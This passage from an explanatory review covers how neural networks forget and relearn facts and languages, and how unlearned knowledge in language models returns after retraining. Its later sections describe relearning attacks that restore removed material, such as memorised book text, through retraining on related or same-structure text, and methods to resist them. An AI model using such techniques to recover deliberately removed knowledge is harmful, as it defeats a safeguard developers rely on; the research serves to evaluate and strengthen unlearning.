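Learning the new facts also shifts each old fact's hidden state differently, because the new keys happen to overlap slightly with the old fact's key. Nothing reverses these shifts, so they accumulate. When the simple network got an old fact from A wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact. The erosion here comes from learning particular new facts, not from random variation between batches as in the grammar experiment.

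Some of the shared bias also remains in the second matrix, which normalisation doesn't correct. Freezing that matrix during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

When the researchers removed the shared direction from every update, recall of the old facts never collapsed, but it still eroded to 45% after 5,000 steps, compared with 51% after ordinary training.

Practising a few old facts had a similarly limited effect. When 16 of the 128 old facts were mixed into training, the lowest accuracy on the others rose from 17% to 50%, but their final accuracy rose only from 54% to 62%. Hinton and Plaut had also found that practising some old pairs restores others. In this network, practice helped mainly by countering a shift that all the old facts shared, and did little to repair damage specific to each one.

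### Removing the shift

For each attribute, Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in the transformer's answer scores across A's facts and subtracted it. This removed the collapse, leaving only the slow decline. In the version with feedforward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%.

They then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. The old facts were 422 ordinary facts, of which it recalled 87% before fine-tuning. The new facts were of two kinds, which they used in separate runs:

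- **Invented people:** the researchers assigned real employers, cities, countries and languages to invented names at random.
- **Real products:** each fact gave the manufacturer of a product, where the model didn't already know it.

None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93% because the training documents always gave an answer straight after the question wording, which made the model favour answers over other continuations. For every old fact it newly got right, the model had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers. Recall then fell in both runs. It partly recovered in the run with invented people, but kept declining in the run with real products even after the model had learned every new fact.

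A common shift should be concentrated in a few directions of the weight change. To remove it, the researchers compared each of 112 weight matrices with its value before fine-tuning and subtracted the largest component of the change, which links one input direction to one output direction. This component accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after removal | New facts recalled | New facts after removal |
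|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size did not change recall of the old facts. Removing the largest component also made the model lose many of the new facts, so the edit might just have returned it to an earlier stage of fine-tuning. To check this, the researchers compared edited and unedited models that recalled the same share of new facts. With real products, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones, compared with 73% for the unedited model.

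The researchers think the decline lasts because a product's name often hints at its manufacturer. A car's name, for example, suggests a carmaker, so the shared direction keeps helping the model choose an answer and training doesn't remove it. An invented person's name gives no such hint. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of facts differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

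### Writing facts one after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied a more extreme case, in which each round of training taught a single fact. They taught Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about four billion weights, twenty invented facts in sequence. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. In some runs, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement in two formats. In others, it trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

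After training on all twenty facts, models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, and models trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. A further experiment separately varied the training for one original fact and ten later facts. Accuracy on the original fact depended little on how the model had learned it. It was about 8 to 9% when the later facts used repeated statements and 44 to 48% when they used varied examples.

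To look for traces of forgotten facts, the researchers tracked the log-probability that the model gave to one standard statement of each fact. They scaled this value so that 0 was its level in the original model and 1 its level just after the model learned the fact. For example, if a statement's log-probability rose from −40 to −10 and later fell to −19.3, the model would have kept 69% of the gain.

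In 54 cases with repeated statements, counting each fact separately in each run, the model failed every question about a fact when tested at the end of the sequence. In these cases it had kept a median of 69% of the original gain. Of its 327 wrong answers, 68.8% contained material from a fact it had learned later.

So learning the fact had lastingly changed the weights, even though the model couldn't answer any of the questions. But the measure doesn't show that the link between Zorvathine and its melting behaviour survived. The log-probability covers a whole sentence, and it could stay high because the model still assigned high probability to the name or to that style of sentence. Comparing it with the log-probability of the same sentence containing a wrong answer would help separate these possibilities.

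O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show that the forgotten facts could be recovered. A relearning test with a matched control, like the one Zhou ran on partly forgotten facts, would be more direct.

The wrong answers look like the result of a shared shift towards the latest facts, but the researchers didn't test for one. The twenty rounds of training also made the model worse at unrelated questions. Even with varied examples, its average score on a set of them fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did, which may explain part of the difference between the two.

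### When to expect a shift and when to expect erosion

When the new training material has similar questions to the old but answers in a different range, the common shift should dominate early in training. If the new facts are arbitrary, the model eventually has to learn each one separately, and the old facts should partly return. The shift should last if some shared feature keeps predicting the new answers. English-only training probably causes a lasting shift, because writing in English is right for every passage, so there is little reason to expect French to return by itself.

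Steady erosion should dominate when the new answers cover the same range as the old ones, as they did with set C, because the pushes in different directions mostly cancel. It should also dominate late in training, once any temporary shift has gone, and for old facts whose answers keep appearing in new facts, as B's did. A broad corpus with one subject removed is probably closer to this case, since training on its text still involves a wide range of answers. Palit and colleagues expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data, although the initial collapse may be more general.

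Testing a model repeatedly during training can reveal a collapse that later reverses, but it can't distinguish a lasting shift from erosion of the stored facts. With real products, recall of the old facts fell from 73% at step 80 to 55% at step 400, as it would under erosion. Removing one component from each weight change raised recall to 79%, so the model still stored many of the facts it had failed to recall.

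## Dropping a language from training and teaching it again

Retraining gives more direct evidence of what a network still stores than repeated testing does. Plantinga and colleagues retrained speech models that had lost German, and Luo and colleagues retrained a text model that had lost French. After long disuse, both kinds of model had to relearn most of the lost language, but the speech models showed a small but clear saving.

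### Adoptees who relearn lost sounds

Plantinga and colleagues designed their experiment to imitate international adoption. Children adopted very early in life into a country with a different language usually forget their birth language, but they may relearn its sounds faster than other people learn them. Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017), in *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention*, tested 29 Dutch-speaking adults who had been adopted from Korea as young children and had no conscious knowledge of Korean. In a short course, the adoptees learned a three-way distinction between Korean consonants faster than 29 matched Dutch speakers.

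*Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017), a companion paper on the same people, gives more detail. The three consonants are all versions of *t* and distinguish the Korean words for daughter, moon and mask. Both groups were equally bad at telling them apart before the course, which had thirteen sessions over 10 to 12 days. The adoptees' lead grew most in the first half of the course. Those who had joined their Dutch families at three to five months old had as large an advantage as those who had arrived at seventeen months or later. An earlier study of students who had taken Korean for about two years found no difference between adoptees and other students, perhaps because the others had caught up by then.

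People who lose a language may keep mostly low-level knowledge of it, such as sensitivity to its sounds. In *Evidence for Preserved Phonetic Sensitivity to Lexical Tones in Chinese International Adoptees*, Chang, Perrachione and Lim found that American adoptees from China distinguished Mandarin tones better than other English speakers but worse than Mandarin speakers. The adoptees did no better than the other English speakers in tests of word meaning and sentence recognition. However, the study included only nine adoptees, and six had some later exposure to Mandarin.

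### Speech models switched from German to French

The speech models had 109.3 million weights. A twelve-layer encoder turned a recording into a representation, and a six-layer decoder predicted the next token from that representation and the text so far. Plantinga and colleagues had about 1,000 hours of recordings in each of German, French and English. They first trained the models on German for 8,400 updates, about five passes through the recordings, after which the models got 13.8% of German words wrong. They then switched abruptly to French.

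To track how the models lost German, the researchers connected the encoder, as it trained on French, to a saved copy of the German decoder. After 4,000 updates, this combination did barely better than the decoder did when its input was scrambled and it had to guess from the preceding German text alone. The decoder was therefore getting almost nothing from the encoder, though the encoder could still have represented German sounds well in a form that the old decoder couldn't use. The models became about as good at French as models trained only on French, with a final accuracy of 93.6% against 93.7%.

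The researchers retrained the models on German once the French training had converged. The German-to-French models showed a 14.3% saving over French-only models (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%) and reached 70% accuracy in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had switched to French from English (10.9% to 14.8%).

The English-to-French models are the better control because they had also learned one language and switched to another. If a French-only model needed 1,000 steps to learn German, an English-to-French model would need about 983 and a German-to-French model about 857. Early training on English would therefore save only about 17 steps, compared with 143 for German, so most of the saving came from having trained on German in particular.

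Still, the models had to repeat about 86% of the work, partly because of the experiment's design. Each language had its own vocabulary of 5,120 tokens, but the models kept the same weights when the vocabulary changed. An output that had stood for a piece of a German word now stood for a piece of a French one, so French training directly overwrote what the decoder knew about German spelling. The saving might also be larger or smaller at a threshold of 90% accuracy than at 70%, which is far from fluent.

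### Finding the trace in the layers

Plantinga and colleagues looked for the surviving knowledge of German in three ways. They first trained linear probes to identify German phonemes (the distinct sounds of the language) from the activity in each encoder layer. The probes were most accurate in layers 5 to 8, so the researchers call these the phonemic layers.

A probe can identify many German phonemes even in a French-only model, since the two languages share sounds. The researchers therefore compared the German-to-French models with French-only models. The German-to-French models had better results in layers 1 to 8, especially layers 1 to 4, but not in layers 9 to 12. The researchers also compared models that had begun with the tested language against models that had begun with a different one, for all six possible switches between the three languages. In layers 1 to 8, the p-value was 0.016,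 the lowest this test can give for six pairs, so the models that had begun with the tested language must have had better results in all six.

The researchers also compared how different models organise the same sounds. They played 500 German clips to each model, recorded which clips produced similar activity, and measured how well these patterns matched between models. They used the match between French-only and German-only models as a lower bound, and the match between models trained on the same language as an upper bound. After about 15,000 updates on French, the German-to-French models stopped drifting away from the German-only ones. In layers 1 to 4, their match with the German-only models stayed about 8.3% of the way from the lower bound to the upper, while higher layers showed almost no trace of the earlier German training.

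The English-to-French models scored 6.3% on the same measure, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. So by this measure, most of the trace could be general familiarity with Germanic sounds, whereas the benefit in the relearning test was almost entirely specific to German. The similarity score is probably a poor guide to how much of the trace helps with relearning.

For a more direct test, Plantinga and colleagues swapped blocks of layers in models trained on German and then French with those of models trained only on French. They trained the models on French for 2,000 steps, letting only the joins between blocks adapt, and then taught both models German. In their results, they report only that the difference in relearning speed was smallest after swapping layers 1 to 4, although they write in their abstract that the advantage disappeared.

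The exchange also gave the French-only model the four layers that had once learned German. If these layers carried the entire advantage, that model should have become the faster one, by about as much as it was slower before. Even a gap near zero would suggest that they carried only about half of the advantage, unless the exchange itself damaged it. The experiment is good evidence that the early layers matter most, but not that only they matter.

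Plantinga and colleagues suggest that early layers resist change because every later layer depends on them, while changing later layers disrupts less of the network. Another possible explanation is that French speech needs many of the same basic sound features as German, so training on French changes them little. Neither explanation implies that the trace would be in the same place in a text model. In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) switched a tiny two-layer text model from English to German or Finnish. The model's representations of English changed most at the very bottom, but the researchers ran each condition only once and after just 70 steps of English.

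### A text model that stops reading French

Luo and colleagues made bilingual documents by translating web pages with a machine translation system and choosing English or French at random for each sentence. They pretrained a model with eight layers and about 34 million weights on these documents for 100,000 steps of 32,768 tokens each, or 3.28 billion tokens, about half of them French. They then trained it for up to another 100,000 steps on documents entirely in English.

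The researchers took copies of the model from four points in the English-only training and retrained each on bilingual text for 10,000 steps. During retraining, they measured the loss on French sentences that followed other French sentences, ignoring the first token of each sentence. By the second token it is usually clear that the sentence is in French, so the loss depends mainly on how well the model knows French, and much less on whether it would have started a sentence in French.

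They compared the copies with three baselines:

- **The original bilingual model:** its loss on French was the level that the copies had to get back to.
- **A model pretrained only on English:** it had no French to recover, so it served as the control.
- **A model with random weights:** it had to learn everything from the beginning.

The English-only model needed less training to learn French than the model with random weights. A model evidently learns a good deal from English that also helps with French. Without the English-only baseline, this transfer would have looked like savings.

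| English-only steps before retraining | Tokens | Share of pretraining | Recovery of French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 million | 0.1% | Almost immediate |
| 1,000 | 33 million | 1% | Nearly as slow as the English-only model |
| 10,000 | 328 million | 10% | Nearly as slow as the English-only model |
| 100,000 | 3.28 billion | 100% | Nearly as slow as the English-only model |

The model had read about 1.6 billion tokens of French, but 33 million tokens of English removed most of its advantage in relearning French. The change happened between steps 100 and 1,000. There are no copies of the model from between those steps, so the retraining test can't narrow the range further.

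Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested how much context helped the model predict French. They replaced the sentences before a French sentence with unrelated French ones and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Early in the English-only training, relevant context helped with French as much as with English. Once the representations of French had begun to deteriorate, after about 100 steps, the benefit for French shrank to almost nothing. By the end of training, the benefit was close to that of a model that had never trained on French.

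The outputs and representations changed in much the same way when the researchers dropped English and kept French, and when they used Turkish instead of French. Turkish grammar is very different from English grammar, so the pattern doesn't depend on the two languages being closely related. However, the researchers report the retraining test only for English and French, and they used only one random seed for each period of single-language training.

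### How the two results fit together

The two experiments roughly agree that after long disuse, the network has to relearn most of the language. Their results look more different than they are because the speech experiment had no test comparable to the one at step 100. Plantinga and colleagues retrained their models only after French training had converged.

The results differ on whether a small saving remains. The speech models had a saving of 13% to 14%, with a confidence interval well above zero. Luo and colleagues describe their model after 1,000 steps as almost the same as the English-only one, but give no figure for the difference. A saving of a few per cent, or perhaps even 13%, could fit that description, and with a single seed it would be hard to distinguish from chance.

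The control may also hide a small saving. If the English-only model pretrained for as long as the bilingual one, it had trained on about 3.3 billion tokens of English. The bilingual model had trained on only about half as much English by step 1,000, so it may have had less general knowledge of English to transfer to French. By step 100,000 it had trained on more English than the control, but it had also trained for twice as long overall, and any loss of plasticity would have slowed its relearning. A control trained on a third language and English, then on English alone, would match the bilingual model better. Plantinga and colleagues used such a control, which is one reason their estimate is more convincing.

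#### Sounds and sentences

A speech encoder receives the same kind of signal in every language, so features that detect a burst of noise or a change in pitch are useful in all of them. Some features tuned to German could therefore survive training on French. By contrast, much of what a text model learns about French, such as which words go together, is no use in English. The 70% threshold in the speech test may also favour surviving sound features, since it covers the early part of learning. Such features might help a lot at that stage and less with rare words later.

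#### Incomplete first training

The speech models had not finished learning German at the switch. A model that trained on German throughout got only 6.2% of words wrong, less than half the error rate at the switch. There is only weak evidence that a more thoroughly learned language leaves a stronger trace. The trace in layers 1 to 4 roughly doubled as the first language's training grew from 3,400 to 5,000 updates, peaked between about 5,000 and 6,700, and had slipped a little by 8,400. The exception among the four switches the researchers tested was English to French, where more training on English always left a stronger trace.

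Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, found something similar in a different kind of speech model. They trained models on English for between 5,000 and 120,000 steps, then on French or Japanese for 120,000 more. The models trained longest on English lost the most ability to tell English sounds apart, while those trained least got better at it. The models with little English had more left to learn and less to lose, so the result doesn't show that they remembered better. Koga and colleagues didn't retrain the models on English, and Plantinga and colleagues report relearning only after 8,400 updates of German, so how savings depend on the length of the first training is still unknown.

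#### Learning rate

Based on learning rate alone, the text model should have remembered more than the speech models. Luo and colleagues pretrained it at a rate that peaked at 0.0006 and fell to 0.00006, then kept that low rate throughout the English-only training. The speech models were still in warm-up when the German training stopped, with the rate at about 70% of its peak. The rate kept rising during the French training, then stayed at the peak. Plantinga and colleagues left out the usual decline so that a falling learning rate couldn't preserve German just by freezing the weights. The French updates were therefore mostly larger than the German ones, but a trace of German still survived.

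This makes the early loss of French harder to explain. In the grammar experiment, noise from random batches eroded representations only long after suppression, and it seems unlikely to do much damage here in a hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.00006. Weight decay is an even less likely cause, because it would shrink an unused weight by only 0.6% over 1,000 steps, and runs without it followed much the same course.

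A steady push from the English text is more plausible, as the model reuses some of its French weights for English. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate only in the grammar experiment. Varying it in the bilingual model too would help distinguish a steady push from noise.

#### Model size and the unit of disuse

A model with 34 million weights may have little room to keep a language it is no longer trained on. Current language models are often hundreds of times larger, and a larger model might learn more English without forgetting its French. This is only a guess, because neither experiment compared models of different sizes.

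It is also unclear how much disuse in a larger model would be equivalent to 1,000 steps here. Suppose a developer pretrained a model on 550 billion tokens and then continued training in batches of 4 million tokens. Matching the number of steps would take 4 billion tokens, and matching the share of pretraining would take 5.5 billion. Matching the number of tokens, 33 million, would take only about eight steps, which is probably far too few because the learning rate limits how far each step can move the weights, regardless of batch size. Steps and learning rate are likely to be a better guide than tokens, but testing this would require retraining larger models after different amounts of disuse.

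## Relearning after deliberate unlearning in language models

Luo and colleagues' model lost its French because its training text no longer contained any. In unlearning, a developer instead trains the model directly against the material it should forget. Most relearning experiments on large language models test recovery after unlearning rather than after disuse. They use larger models than the disuse experiments and often test knowledge from ordinary pretraining.

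### What unlearning trains a model to do

An unlearning run usually has two sets of examples. The forget set contains what the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains what the model should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual gradient step so that the loss on the forget set goes up. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

training loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

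Here α sets how strongly the training protects the retained material. Other methods train the model to give wrong answers or refuse. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) instead pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set towards a random pattern.

All these methods push the model steadily away from chosen outputs or representations, and developers usually stop once it fails the test. That may take only tens or hundreds of steps, which leaves little time for random variation between batches to erode the knowledge. If the model then recovers quickly, unlearning had mostly suppressed the knowledge. But quick recovery is weak evidence of how well the same knowledge would survive disuse, which has no targeted push but may last for many thousands of steps.

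### Facts left out of the retraining

Retraining a model on facts it has forgotten may simply teach them again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this objection to fine-tuning tests in general. Deeb and Roger (2024) had already avoided the problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by retraining models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on others.

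They began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true date had been 1949, a model that had completely unlearned the date should have ended up with weights that were not predictably different. Formally, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the right answer, Y, is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can compute how much unlearned information remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with held-out facts. One of their sets paired major twentieth-century events with their years. They divided each set into five parts of 157 facts and made Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion weights, unlearn all five. They then retrained it on four parts (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. Knowing the year of one event barely helps in guessing the year of another, so any held-out facts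 that came back must have been in the weights already. The unlearning used plain text, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions.

They scored the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for facts from pretraining. This held for gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%.

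The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that guesses among four options gets 25% right. If the original model scored 70%, for example, the retrained model would score 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score.

#### Facts taught by fine-tuning

The results differed for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning before making it unlearn them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after the same retraining, so the two methods left little that this retraining could recover.

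Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make its effects easier to undo. If so, tests on invented facts, which are taught by fine-tuning, may overstate both how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge and how much disuse destroys. For example, Zhou measured savings for single facts taught by fine-tuning, and knowledge from pretraining might survive better.

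#### Hiding each fact separately

If unlearning hides each fact separately, retraining on some facts might not restore the others. Deeb and Roger tested this by teaching a model birthdays while training only the first half of its layers. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays while training only the second half, so the information should have remained in the first half. The model also had to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays, so it couldn't refuse all such questions. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining soon brought it back up to 83%.

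This makes the test more convincing, but a low score still wouldn't prove that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger expect that retraining could fail if different facts were hidden in different parts of the model, such as different layers.

### Recovery from related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that retraining can restore forgotten answers even when the retraining text includes none of them. In one experiment, they trained a chat model until it had memorised an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, used gradient ascent to make it unlearn the excerpt, then retrained it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, with no text from the excerpt.

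To test the model, researchers gave it the first half of each of fifteen 80-word passages and compared its continuation with the original. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average score was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.19 after it and 0.78 after retraining. With four other unlearning methods, the score recovered to between 0.44 and 0.72. General facts about the characters couldn't have taught the model the exact wording, so it must have kept much of the original text.

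They also used fictional authors from TOFU, a standard set of questions and answers for unlearning research. After unlearning, a model that had known the book *Le Petit Sultan* gave the book's title as "Tensor Law". Retraining on questions about another book by the same author restored the correct title. Retraining recovered such titles more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. Too much retraining also lowered the success rate.

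#### A pair of names

Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning makes each word of a text less likely but leaves the associations between words intact. They tested this on lists of first names. A model memorised lists in which Mark often followed Anthony, then unlearned them until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it on the same lists, but cut each one off at Anthony so that Mark never appeared after it.

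The table gives the share of test prompts for which the model produced the pair.

| Retraining steps | 1 repetition of the pair | 3 repetitions | 5 repetitions | 7 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The model recovered the pair more easily when it had encountered the pair more often. This is consistent with the geometric account of partial relearning, in which training on one item helps recover another if the two depend on overlapping directions in weight space.

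Other retraining texts worked less well. Lists of English women's names restored the pair for 20% of prompts, and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it for only 9%, no better than gibberish. So the name alone was not enough, and the form of the text seemed to matter too.

### Subject matter or sentence structure

Researchers at first attributed this kind of recovery mainly to subject matter. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, sorted retraining texts by their relevance to the forgotten topic, and more relevant texts restored more of the forgotten knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two problems with that comparison. The text sets differed in size, so a model trained once through a larger set received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during retraining, so a single test at the end could miss the peak.

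When Yoon and colleagues trained models on each text for the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, relevant text lost most of its advantage over irrelevant text. In a test on Harry Potter, training on mock-Latin filler restored about as much of the unlearned knowledge as training on text about the characters.

They then separated subject from sentence structure, using the invented authors from TOFU. A model unlearned everything about ten authors, and the test asked for their full names, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. They compared two retraining sets:

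- **Same subject:** questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as where one of them was born, but none asking for a name.
- **Same structure:** questions asking for the full names of other authors, whom the model had not unlearned.

The second set restored the forgotten names better than the first with all three unlearning methods tested, even though only the first set contained those names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set restored none of them, however long it continued, while the second set needed only a few updates. The questions in the first set already included the names, so the model could copy them into its answers without having to recall them from a birthplace or date.

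To explain the result, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into its stock phrasing ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself. During unlearning, the loss rose more on the stock phrasing than on the names. The questions and answers in the forget set all had much the same form, so suppressing that form was an easy way to increase the loss. Training on other authors' names then restored the form, and the model recovered the forgotten names too. Zheng and colleagues' model similarly recovered invented biographies once it had practised answering that kind of question again.

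To address this, Yoon and colleagues had another language model rephrase the forget set's questions in many ways before unlearning. The loss then rose about equally on phrasing and names, and after 50 unlearning steps, retraining on same-structure questions no longer restored any names. The names may have been erased, but retraining on other text might still have restored them.

### Comparison with a model that never had the material

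None of these language experiments had the ideal control, a model trained from the start without the forgotten material. Training one takes much less compute for small image networks. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten categories, then made them unlearn 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane images.

The images to be unlearned were of unusual-looking aeroplanes. A network can recognise a typical aeroplane whether or not it has trained on that particular image, so its accuracy on typical images wouldn't show whether it remembered them. After unlearning, accuracy on the unusual images was about 50%, close to that of a control network trained from scratch without them.

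Siddiqui and colleagues then trained both networks on the retained images alone. For several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%, while the control's accuracy stayed at about 50%. The recovery must therefore have come from a trace of the forgotten images, not from learning more about aeroplanes in general.

*UnAct* (2026) reports a more direct measurement of savings, in which the retraining data included the forgotten images. After five retraining steps, each using five images from a forgotten category, one unlearned network recognised 87.3% of the images in that category and another recognised 33.6%. A control network that had never trained on the category recognised none.

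The control needs the same retraining as the unlearned model, because retraining can change the control too. In *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studied networks that store facts as links between entities, the control was a model trained without the forgotten facts, and it also got better at them when retrained on other facts. Comparing the retrained unlearned model with the control before retraining would have made all of that improvement look like memory.

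#### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the unlearning methods most resistant to relearning were generally those that had moved the weights furthest from their original values. They used this finding to build two new methods. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retained images, and the other directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both made relearning much harder but also lowered accuracy on new images.

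One of their comparisons comes close to ordinary disuse. Further training on the retained images alone didn't make the network forget the removed images at all. With weight decay added, it did forget, and it resisted relearning better than many networks trained directly against the removed images. This agrees with the grammar experiment, in which strong weight decay sped up forgetting. But the network was still learning to recognise other aeroplanes, which probably helped it remember the removed ones. Removing a whole subject from the training data might cause more forgetting.

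### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Large changes to the weights can also ruin the model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies forgetting in two ways. Forgetting is reversible if brief retraining nearly restores performance on the forget set, and irreversible if a large loss remains. It is catastrophic if the model also loses material it was supposed to keep, and non-catastrophic otherwise. A developer who wants to erase something wants forgetting that is irreversible but non-catastrophic.

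They had Yi-6B, a language model with six billion weights, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in a series of 100 requests. They then briefly retrained it on the whole forget set. The table gives their results for gradient ascent at three learning rates. Accuracy on the forget set started at 78.9%.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | Shift in representations after unlearning |
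|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133.2 |

The last column measures how far the average internal activity had moved from the original model's, along its two main directions of variation. Accuracy had collapsed in all three cases, but the representations had moved very far only at the highest learning rate, which was also the only case where retraining failed. The size of the shift therefore predicted recovery better than accuracy did. But because no case had a shift between 11.5 and 133.2, the table can't show where recovery begins to fail.

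Because the retraining used the forget set itself, some of the recovery could be new learning. The retained material is better evidence because the retraining text didn't include it. At the middle learning rate, accuracy on this material fell from 65.5% to 6.2% and then returned to 65.0%, so unlearning had evidently suppressed much of the knowledge without removing it.

The failure at the highest learning rate is harder to interpret. Accuracy on the retained material also fell to zero and recovered only to 1.8%, so the model was broken in general. It may have lost plasticity as well as knowledge. Teaching it something completely new would have helped to test this.

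Xu and colleagues found one case of unlearning that they call seemingly irreversible and non-catastrophic. They used a method that updates only selected weights, which cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 37.8% and on the retained material from 65.5% to 55.9%. Retraining on some of the retained material raised accuracy on the forget set only to 46.9%. The loss may still be reversible, because they didn't retrain this model on any of the forget set, and a tenth of that set had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments.

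### Dominant and minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's internal activity varies most across inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor components account for the rest.

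Unlearning mostly moved the activity along the dominant components. Retraining then reversed most of that movement, often more than 90% of it, while reversing much less along the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share that retraining reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activity along a component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant component, it will have reversed only about 2% of the change along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Ten times as much retraining would raise that 2% to about 21%. The derivation assumes that the model responds roughly linearly to small changes in its weights, and that the retraining text varies along the same dominant directions as the forgotten text.

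This fits the earlier results. Many questions share stock phrasing, so suppressing it probably moves the activity along dominant components, and any text with similar phrasing can move it back. Palit and colleagues also found that one large component of the change in each weight matrix accounted for much of the loss of old facts after ordinary fine-tuning.

To make unlearning last longer, Xiao and colleagues removed the dominant components from the model's activity before calculating the unlearning loss. They tested this on Deeb and Roger's dated events, again retraining on 80% of the facts and testing the model on the rest. They also tried an existing technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients instead. The original model scored 68.4%.

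| Method | Held-out accuracy before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| RMU with the new loss | 30.8% | 54.9% |
| RMU with filtered gradients | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| RMU with both | 31.7% | 33.7% |

Filtering the gradients accounted for most of the improvement, and the new loss made only a modest difference by itself. Together, they almost stopped the facts from returning. RMU still had side effects, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 65.1% before unlearning to 57.2%. When Xiao and colleagues combined the same two techniques with a different unlearning method, held-out accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.9%, and the general score stayed at 63.8%.

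Slow relearning might not mean that the information is gone. A change along minor components could hide a fact without destroying it, in a way that ordinary retraining rarely reverses. The account also suggests that long disuse may differ from unlearning, because random variation between batches may spread its damage over many minor directions, where retraining would be slow to repair it. Xiao and colleagues didn't test this.

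### Unlearning that resisted relearning

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest exception to rapid recovery. Its method trains a model to answer every question in the forget set with "No idea", using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gradient towards "No idea" is close to zero while the model gives that answer a very low probability, which avoids the large early changes that damage a model under some other methods. A second loss term keeps the model's answers to the retained questions close to the original ones.

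Singh and colleagues used 100 questions about five historical subjects, such as the Salem witch trials and the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883. Their test was unusually strict because they asked each question in many different ways and counted the fact as remembered if the model answered any version correctly. By this standard, a Llama model with three billion weights got 76% of the facts right before unlearning and none afterwards. Unlearning barely changed the quality of its answers to ordinary requests.

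They then retrained the model on the forgotten facts about two of the subjects and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 (15%) after 1,000. That final score was about a fifth of the original model's accuracy on the full set. In another test, a model that had unlearned 20 facts about Salem was retrained on ten of them and then answered only one of the other ten correctly.

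Retraining recovered much less after longer unlearning. After 200 steps of unlearning, retraining on the retained questions brought back 23% of the forgotten facts. After 400 steps, it brought back only 3%, although both models had answered almost none of the questions before retraining. The longer run may have erased more or suppressed the answers more deeply. In the grammar experiment, relearning slowed as the deleted rules became less likely, even while a probe could still find them.

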